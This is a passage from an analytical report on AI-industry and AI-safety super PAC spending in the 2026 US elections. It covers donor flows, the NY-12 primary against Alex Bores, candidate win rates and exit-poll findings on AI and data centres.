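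The gap between the network's claims and its filings persisted in January 2026, when it claimed to have raised $125 million and NOTUS found $50.3 million in the lead committee's filing. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February, which left the claim about $49 million above what the super PACs had reported. A second gift that the Brockmans promised but never made could account for about half of that difference. The rest may have gone to Build American AI or to committees for state elections, or donors may never have paid it. In September, Scripps News still described the network as funded by $125 million from donors.

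Totals for the network can also count the same money twice. Citation Needed adds up the committees' receipts to get $80.8 million, but this appears to include $5 million that the lead committee passed to Think Big. Spending totals have the same problem. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the lead committee had spent $24.39 million by the end of March without buying any advertisements for or against federal candidates. It had sent $20 million of this to its two arms, which then reported spending it themselves.

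The difference between the FEC figure of $37.3 million and the $54 million of election spending probably has several causes. The FEC figure covers only direct spending on races for Congress, so it leaves out state contests such as the Florida governor's election, where the network spent over $2 million. The $54 million probably also includes fees for consultants and lawyers.

Public First's figures are harder to check. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports the group's 30 June announcement, and nobody outside the group can confirm the total. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, which was about a quarter of the total. Anthropic gave another $20 million three weeks later, bringing its share to $40 million out of at least $100 million, or no more than 40 percent. Both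 shares are lower than the one reported by Scripps News, which wrote after the June announcement that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic.

If Anthropic's money could not be used for elections, Public First had $60 million available for them from the total it had announced, slightly less than the $63 million it says it spent on the midterms. In that case, it must have raised more after June or counted some spending that was not on candidates.

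Press reports often combine these different kinds of figures, but CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) separates them. The two networks had spent at least $44 million on candidates by the end of June, according to FEC data, and they said they had raised more than $200 million.

The networks are large for single-issue groups but not for US politics. Their highest reported totals for the midterms add up to about $117 million, while NDTV Profit puts Fairshake's spending in the same elections at $166 million. AI executives also give money elsewhere. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites an analysis by the watchdog Public Citizen that found leading AI executives who met Trump in September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects associated with him. They may have had many reasons for giving besides AI rules.

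### Meta and the smaller committees

Meta funded its own committees, which concentrated on state politics, putting $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California committee. According to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, Meta divided the money among four super PACs that supported candidates of both parties, particularly in states considering AI bills or limits on data centres. The committees returned $25 million to Meta in July and August, reducing its net contribution to $40 million, although many reports still give the original $65 million.

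OpenAI as a company funds none of these groups. In February its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*). A donation by its president to Leading the Future made this policy hard for the public to see.

On the side of regulation, Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from technology workers. It wants strong AI-safety rules and workers' rights, and it campaigns against the political spending of AI billionaires. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the group had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, when Leading the Future's lead committee had $31.5 million. Guardrails Alliance later spent over $1 million in each of two House races, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For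 ‘Leading The Future’*, which relies on a TechCrunch report.

Late in the campaign, Leading the Future's network added a fourth committee, Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. It began advertising only in mid-October. As of 1 December, it had spent $2.51 million on one Senate candidate, but Transformer listed no income for it because the latest figures ran only to 30 September. Voters could learn which network the committee belonged to but could not look up its donors before the election.

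### From a donor to an advertisement

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for the first quarter, makes it possible to follow one donation:

1. On 11 February, A16Z Capital Management, a company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz, gave the lead committee $25 million. The filing attributes half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz.
2. On 24 February the committee gave $5 million to Think Big and $5 million to American Mission. On 4 March it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, which works on state elections and therefore does not report its spending to the FEC.
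3. American Mission paid about $372,000 to air an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Federal law requires such an advertisement to name the committee that paid for it, so a viewer would have seen the name American Mission. With some effort, the viewer could then have found the lead committee in American Mission's filings, and Andreessen and Horowitz in the lead committee's filings.

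Nobody can trace the money for Gober's advertisement to particular donations, because each committee pools its donations in one account. Older donations may have paid for it, since the lead committee already had $39 million at the start of the year and had given American Mission $5 million in December. That older money also came almost entirely from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans.

On the other side, Jobs and Democracy PAC bought advertisements supporting Bores. Axios reports that between April and June it received $3.3 million from Public First PAC, whose filings list Amodei among its donors. It received nearly $10 million more from the nonprofit Public First Action. For about three-quarters of the combined total, public records name only the nonprofit and not its donors.

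Anthropic (2026) publicly announced its first gift to Public First Action in February. In July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither of its gifts could be used to influence the election of any candidate. If Public First Action respected this condition, other donors paid for the advertisements, and the public does not know who most of them are.

The condition also limits election spending less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on elections and half on educating the public. If a company then gives it $10 million for education only, the group can spend all of the original $20 million on elections, doubling its election spending without using any of the company's money for it. Outsiders cannot tell how much this happened at Public First Action because the group does not publish sufficiently detailed accounts.

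Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that Public First Action gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. Latino Victory Fund then spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Colorado, and $1 million on advertisements against his opponent. Neither group disclosed the arrangement before the primary on 30 June, and Latino Victory Fund did not have to report the gift until later in July. A spokesman for Public First said that it had not paid for any particular advertisement, and that Latino Victory Fund had decided which ones to run.

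This was legal, and Latino Victory Fund had endorsed Rutinel months earlier. But primary voters could not know that a group concerned with AI was paying for the campaign. Critics make the same complaint about Leading the Future's advertisements on immigration.

Based on the filings, Public First's election money was harder to trace than that of its opponent, Leading the Future. Think Big and American Mission had received $40 million from Leading the Future's lead committee by the end of June. That is more than the $34.8 million they spent on federal candidates in the whole campaign, so named donors can account for all of that spending. But Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, discloses no more about its donors than Public First Action does.

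### Campaigns outside elections

An issue campaign might urge viewers to tell their senators to back a single national AI standard. Such campaigns can run all year and generally do not appear in the FEC's records of election spending.

Build American AI campaigns for the light-touch side, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). Citation Needed, a critic, describes the group's campaigns and "grassroots" organising as an attempt to present support for the industry as broad public opinion. Some participants may well be sincere, but nobody can judge how much of the support is spontaneous without knowing what the group spends to produce it.

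More is known about the money on the safety side because Anthropic chose to publish its gifts. All $40 million is meant to pay for public education and policy work, so officially Anthropic is funding an issue campaign, not an election campaign. Irreplaceable's campaign for a halt is also an issue campaign on the safety side.

US charities may not campaign for candidates, so philanthropists mostly support AI-safety advocates in other ways. Open Philanthropy, for example, supported the fellows who advised Congress. Comparing only the super PACs leaves out this money and whatever Build American AI receives.

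### Donors who changed their minds

The super PAC Leading the Future said Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group told The New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but that the money never arrived.

Many of Brockman's colleagues disliked the first gift, and some saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stresses that Brockman had given the money in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also condemns astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement. About ten days later Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt terrible that the super PAC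 had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more "at this time".

The public learned of this only at the end of September. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the pressure from staff. Guardrails Alliance, to which OpenAI employees had promised more than $200,000 in July, also credited pressure from inside and outside the company. Congressman Greg Casar said that progressives had worked to make Leading the Future "toxic". Casar and Guardrails Alliance both benefit from appearing effective, but Brockman's message supports the claim about staff pressure.

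NDTV Profit reports that the staff protests came after the Bores race, but Brockman wrote his message before New York voted on 23 June. Bores's defeat therefore cannot have caused the withdrawal, although the campaign against him may have. The message does not indicate that Brockman had changed his views on regulation. In a May interview, he had said only that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

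Ron Conway broke with the network in mid-October 2026. He said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. Two years earlier, he had left the crypto super PAC Fairshake. CoinDesk's *Top Democratic Donor Leaves Crypto Super PAC* (2024) reports that he had given it $500,000 and left because it was spending $12 million to defeat Brown. He argued that this undermined the Democratic leader in the Senate, who was trying to pass a crypto bill.

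Conway's $500,000 was less than 1 percent of what Leading the Future's super PACs had raised, but he was the network's only named Democratic funder, so his departure weakened its claim to be bipartisan. Brockman's second gift would have increased the total by about a third. Without it, the network still had $34 million in cash shortly before the election, so it did not hold back spending for lack of money.

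Meta has not said why its committees returned $25 million. Its spokesperson told The New York Times only that the refunds were part of "adjustments". The company may have lost confidence in the strategy, or the committees may have found fewer races worth entering.

While these donors were withdrawing, the other side's donors were giving more. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the ten days up to 30 June, a period that included Bores's defeat. Its organisers attributed this to anger at the spending against candidates like him, though nobody can verify the sum. If they are right, an industry that punishes one legislator to frighten others also helps its opponents raise money.

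## The 2026 elections

Leading the Future spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district than on any other race in 2026. The Manhattan district is safely Democratic, so the winner of the 23 June primary was almost certain to go to Congress. Jerry Nadler, its long-serving congressman, wanted his former aide Micah Lasher, a state assemblyman, to succeed him. Lasher's strongest rival was another assemblyman, Alex Bores.

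### Why the industry opposed Bores

Bores had worked in technology for nearly a decade, partly at Palantir, before he entered politics and co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Common Dreams reports that Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated." Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, complained of a "random legislator in New York state" who would "make us lose to China."

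The disagreement was narrower than this language suggests. Leading the Future supports the RAISE Act in the form Governor Hochul accepted, and CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version. Hochul had already weakened the bill, so attacking Bores made sense mainly as a message to other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says in an interview for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians."

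Bores said the network targeted him because the companies did not want to face someone in Congress who had beaten them before and understood their business. He was also unlikely to win. When the network entered the race in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10 percent chance and Lasher 61 percent, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. A group that wants a reputation for ending careers takes little risk by attacking a candidate who will probably lose anyway, though nobody has shown that the network reasoned this way.

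### What the advertisements said

The network's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from its employees, and receiving help from rival super PACs. Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. These attacks did not address whether AI is dangerous or what developers should have to disclose.

Bores often talked about AI, but mostly about its everyday effects. He wrote in The Nation about children's brains, jobs, the environment and the concentration of wealth, and did not mention extinction. But his platform included independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch. In April he added a plan to tax AI use and shares in frontier developers, and to pay people the proceeds as compensation for lost work.

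Elsewhere, both networks mostly avoided the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune found that most of their advertisements in Texas did not mention it. Leading the Future's Republican arm called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and came closest to the subject by praising his support for technology investment to "defeat China". News Times (2026) quotes an AI-funded advertisement for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, that praised her for standing up to "big pharma" and fighting for local jobs.

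A candidate who wins this way has no mandate from voters on AI, but the sponsor may still gain influence because the new member of Congress knows who paid.

### Twenty-seven million dollars and 103,000 votes

Several committees spent money in the race, so the figures for Bores vary. The table uses Transformer's count from the day after the primary.

| Who paid | For or against | Amount |
|---|---|---|
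| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (funded by AI workers and people linked to AI safety) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York | For Lasher | At least $10 million |

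Super PACs spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, according to Transformer. After the November election, NDTV Profit reported a figure of $15 million for Public First alone, which may include spending that the group had not yet reported in June. Employees of AI companies gave another $450,000 directly to his campaign.

Headlines called the race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. But OpenAI as a company spent nothing on it, and Anthropic says its donations to Public First could not be spent on elections.

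Late on election night, Lasher had 40,106 votes (39 percent) and Bores had 35,822 (35 percent), according to Saltonstall and Seltz (2026) in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 11 percent. The health-care activist Nina Schwalbe took 7 percent and the Trump critic George Conway 6 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

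Lasher's 39 percent implies that officials had counted about 103,000 votes by then, so the AI groups had spent roughly $260 per vote. The gap between the two men was 4,284 votes, or 4.2 percentage points.

Experiments on political advertising help estimate whether the attacks could have produced Lasher's lead over Bores. In the 2016 presidential tests, an average advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 points, which here would be about 720 votes. If all 720 people switched from Bores to Lasher, the lead would grow by 1,440 votes, a third of its actual size. Swayable's average for 2018 was 2.3 points, or about 2,370 votes, which would change the lead by 4,740 votes, slightly more than its actual size.

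The attacks could have decided the race if they were as effective as the higher estimate suggests, nearly every voter saw them, and the much larger sum spent for Bores achieved little, which is possible but unlikely. The figures are also discouraging for his supporters, who spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost.

### Did the attack help him?

Bores did much better than people had expected when the network announced its campaign against him. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, but the polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead. On the day before the vote, the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 31 percent.

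Several commentators concluded that the attack had backfired. Before the vote, Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that the crypto industry's methods do not work for AI. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat.

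The attack gave Bores national press coverage and gave donors a reason to help him. But candidates often rise in the polls as voters get to know them and weaker rivals fade, and by June he also had $19 million of advertising supporting him. Lasher's odds also rose over the same period, from 61 to 68 percent. Polls can't separate these causes because they can't show how Bores would have done if nobody had spent money on either side.

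His defeat also has simpler explanations. Nadler and Hochul endorsed Lasher, who had been Hochul's director of policy, and Bloomberg put at least as much money behind him as Leading the Future spent against Bores. In a crowded Democratic primary, such support could easily add four points.

### What the network gained

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had criticised SB 1047 and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

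In its election-night statement, the network praised "strong and smart guardrails" but did not celebrate the result or mention Bores. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes Brad Carson of Public First, who called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because it had shown how much money AI-safety advocates could raise. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed." He has a point, since Public First had wanted to show that it could elect a champion of regulation and failed.

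The network's later conduct is better evidence of whether it meant to frighten legislators than either side's spin. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale, and by the end of the year Bores was still the only federal candidate it had opposed. Legislators in other states may still have noticed that Bores faced $8 million in attacks for writing a bill, and the election results would not show whether any of them decided not to write one.

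### The other primaries

The two networks did well in most other primaries. By the end of June, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, two had yet to face their primaries, and one had lost. Public First had won 10 of 11 races, losing only Bores's.

The amounts Leading the Future spent on its two largest Illinois campaigns explain little about the results. According to figures that Guardrails Alliance, an opponent of the network, published from FEC data, it spent $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in the 2nd district, and $1.14 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won in the 8th. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the money helped Bean defeat several left-wing opponents, but doesn't address how she would have done without it.

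In Texas the network concentrated on open Republican seats. By late February it had spent about $747,000 on Gober and paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. He and Jessica Steinmann, on whom the network spent $511,000, both won their nominations. Outside money is more likely to make a difference in races like these, where there is no incumbent and voters may hardly know the candidates.

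The network's help for Tom Sell in Lubbock is harder to count as influence. Sell won 40 percent of the vote in the first round without the network's help, more than double any opponent's share. The network then spent $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff. He apparently won, since Jackson was the only loser in CNBC's tally.

Later in the spring, Fox News reported that Leading the Future was also backing two Senate frontrunners endorsed by Trump, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. In California it supported Jay Obernolte, the congressman who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan.

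Public First's most important primary victory was probably Valerie Foushee's in North Carolina. Nida Allam challenged Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, from the left, and a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee. NDTV Profit says she won narrowly, which would make this one of the few races that the money could plausibly have decided. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed to primary victory". Allam was not the AI industry's candidate, so the result is also weak evidence that voters were choosing between positions on AI.

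The networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Donalds had come out in favour of the kind of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose, and he won. His victory counts as an electoral win for Leading the Future, but Public First gained more on policy.

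### Why both networks spent less in the autumn

Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries. Leading the Future considered money more effective in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and influence their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The network spent $27.38 million on primaries, about half of the $54 million or more that NDTV Profit reports for the whole campaign.

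Research on campaigns partly supports the decision to focus on primaries, where voters seem easier to persuade. In a safe district, the winner of the primary also usually keeps the seat for years. Taking sides in a general election can antagonize the other party, a serious drawback for groups that want allies in both.

Public First has not given a similar explanation. In July Carson told CNBC that his group would spend in 50 to 60 races, and the group announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress. NDTV Profit's post-election tally lists only 17 congressional candidates. Some of the planned races may have been for state offices. The group had also put almost a quarter of its $63 million into the Bores race.

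Part of the retreat may only reflect how spending is counted. Public First gave $3 million to a separate committee that supported the San Francisco congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. A count of direct support would leave out that money, as well as the $2 million that went to Latino Victory Fund during Manny Rutinel's primary in Colorado.

### November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The winners included Wiener and Rutinel, who each wrote one of the best-known state AI laws. Wiener's bills concerned catastrophes, while Rutinel's Colorado law dealt with discrimination by software.

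The largest loss for the light-touch side was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Two committees in Leading the Future's network, American Mission and Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Graham. (NDTV Profit gives "more than $4.1 million".)

Backing Graham became risky only later. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that in September the network announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in four states, including South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Building the Future spent its money in the last weeks, when the seat was clearly in danger. Graham finished with 46.5 percent. If nearly all the other votes went to Andrews, Graham lost by about seven points and would have needed 3.5 percent of voters to switch to him, five times the average effect of an advertisement in the 2016 tests.

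The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the House. Aaron Flint's Montana district was considered reliably Republican when Leading the Future began supporting him in the spring, but he lost in November. So did Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, whom the network also supported. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Flint and a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. It could claim both results as victories, but Flint was running as a Republican in a very bad year for Republicans.

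Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, was Leading the Future's clearest success in a competitive seat. Even in that race, the network spent its $300,000 during the primaries, not the general election.

The table gives the sums and results for some of these races.

| Candidate | Race | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina House primary | Public First, over $1.6 million for | Won |
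| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd, primary | Leading the Future, $1.43 million for | Lost |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th, primary | Leading the Future, $1.14 million for | Won |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas House primary | Leading the Future, $747,000 for | Won |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California House | Public First, $3 million to an allied committee | Won |
| Byron Donalds (R) | Governor of Florida | Leading the Future, over $2 million for; Public First also for | Won |
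| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future for; Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against | Lost |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network, $4.8 million for | Lost |

### What the win rates measure

NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, or 85 percent. Two races were still undecided at the time, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate seat in Mississippi, so the final figure is between 85 and 90 percent. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, or 59 percent.

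Leading the Future's win rate is less impressive given how often such candidates win anyway. Usually, more than nine in ten House members who run for re-election win, and Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the AI groups mostly support incumbents. The network's other candidates often ran for open seats that their party was expected to hold.

As an invented example, suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 percent chance. It should expect about 43 winners (38.8 from the safe seats and 4 from the others) even if its money has no effect. If the money raised each of the eight doubtful candidates' chances to 60 percent, which would be a remarkable effect, the expected total would rise by less than one seat, and luck alone could easily change it by two. A result of 41 to 43 wins out of 48 is therefore compatible with either no influence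 or a great deal of it.

For comparison, Citation Needed's *Elections* lists candidates who received only direct donations from AI companies and executives, in races where no AI super PAC took part. It also gives the Cook Political Report's forecasts from late October. Fourteen of these candidates reached a general election whose result was known. The forecasts favoured one side in 13 of those races, and the favoured side won every time. The remaining candidate was in a toss-up and lost. The donors had given to both Roy Cooper and Michael Whatley, who were running against each other for the Senate in North Carolina. A high win rate among candidates like these mostly shows that donors chose people who were already likely to win.

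The same reasoning applies to criticism of Public First. Its 59 percent win rate need not mean that its money was wasted, because a group that backed only candidates in toss-up races would expect to win about half the time. Party also affected the rate. UA.News reports that several of the group's Republicans lost while its Democrats did better, as one would expect in a year when the whole country moved towards the Democrats.

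Better evidence of influence would come from comparing each candidate with similar unfunded ones, or from following how the winners vote in Congress. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that these groups mainly try to "elect kindred spirits" and do not try to convert opponents. If he is right, the winners would vote much the same way on AI without the money. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that candidates notice who spends on their behalf, and that even candidates who get no such help may fear a group with millions to spend.

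Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was among the candidates who benefited most from Leading the Future's money. After winning, he called for "federal guardrails" on a technology he said could "destroy our kids". He may be an early test of whether the group's spending influences the positions of candidates it supports.

### What voters told the exit polls

The main source on voters' reasons is the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people by the research company SSRS for the Associated Press and several television networks. Most of the interviews took place between 22 October and 3 November, and only some of the respondents were chosen at random.

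Fifty-six percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Times Leader's *Trump’s economic policies to blame, The AP Voter Poll shows* reports that about 90 percent said this about the cost of living. Only about a quarter of voters called AI "crucial", while roughly 30 percent called it "major". A slim majority called government corruption crucial, and about half said the same of high prices.

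The 56 percent figure also combines concerns about AI with concerns about data centres. Voters who feared that a data centre would raise their electricity bills would have answered yes, as would those who worried about jobs or expected AI to kill their children. News reports made this worse by describing the answers differently. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* says that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, while the Associated Press mentions only AI. Separate questions about AI and data centres would have been better.

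Respondents to the poll could also call several things crucial without ranking them. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th. Rogelberg reported this ranking in June, before the Hugging Face break-in.

News organisations also reported different figures for how many voters think AI will hurt society more than help it. The Associated Press says about six in ten, and NDTV Profit cites an NBC exit poll that found two-thirds. The gap may come from how each report treated people who did not answer. If 62 percent said AI would hurt, 32 percent said it would help and 6 percent did not answer, a report could give 62 percent of everyone or 66 percent of those who answered. The networks also keep adjusting their results as officials count more votes, and NBC may have used a somewhat different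 sample. By either figure, a clear majority of voters were pessimistic about AI.

### Data centres

Voters objected most strongly to AI's data centres. CBS News found that large majorities opposed having one in their community, nationally and in every state with a close Senate race. In the states it examined, this was true in cities, suburbs and rural areas. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centre construction.

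Democratic candidates benefited from campaigning against data centres. Gina Hinojosa did so in Texas and became governor-elect. Sherrod Brown did so in Ohio and won a Senate seat two years after Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, spent more than $40 million to defeat him. His return weakens the warning Fairshake meant to send other politicians, who have less reason to fear such an attack if they expect to recover from it.

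Activists and strategists credited the issue with much of the Democrats' success. Shaunna Thomas, the founder of Guardrails Alliance, described a "revolt against data centers", and the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that promises to beat China "did not resonate at all" where they needed to. But Thomas raises money to fight the AI industry, and inflation was clearly a larger cause of the result. Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in a year, and about two-thirds of voters blamed Trump's policies for it.

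Most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but that doesn't show that the issue changed their votes. Democrats were already more critical of AI, so many of these people would have voted the same way anyway. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. In a Utah primary in June, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a huge proposed data centre a central issue against Congressman Blake Moore. Moore, who did not oppose the project outright, won.

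### How much of this was about extinction?

Very little of the evidence from the election concerns extinction directly. The published exit-poll questions covered data centres and harm to society, and a person can answer both without having thought about losing control of AI. Earlier CBS polling had found that much of the opposition to data centres came from worries about the environment and resources. Electricity was also partly a cost-of-living issue, and voters ranked the cost of living far above AI.

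Lasher promised to protect "our kids, our jobs, our environment", and Andrews's technology policies included phone-free schools and protecting children online. After her re-election, Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and require transparency from AI developers. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, which is closer to the concerns of AI-safety advocates than these other proposals.

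Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won decisively in Georgia, said on election night that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their technology could end humanity. He used the danger to attack the people who build AI, much as Bores had attacked "oligarchs" in his concession speech. This may be the most persuasive way to raise the subject with voters who already resent billionaires, but it makes it hard to tell whether they are reacting to the risk or to the billionaires.

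In the October ABC poll, a third of adults saw a high risk of extinction from AI, so some voters must have had that risk in mind. Exit pollsters could estimate how many by asking voters who called AI crucial to choose their main reason from a list that included jobs, electricity prices, children's safety and loss of human control.
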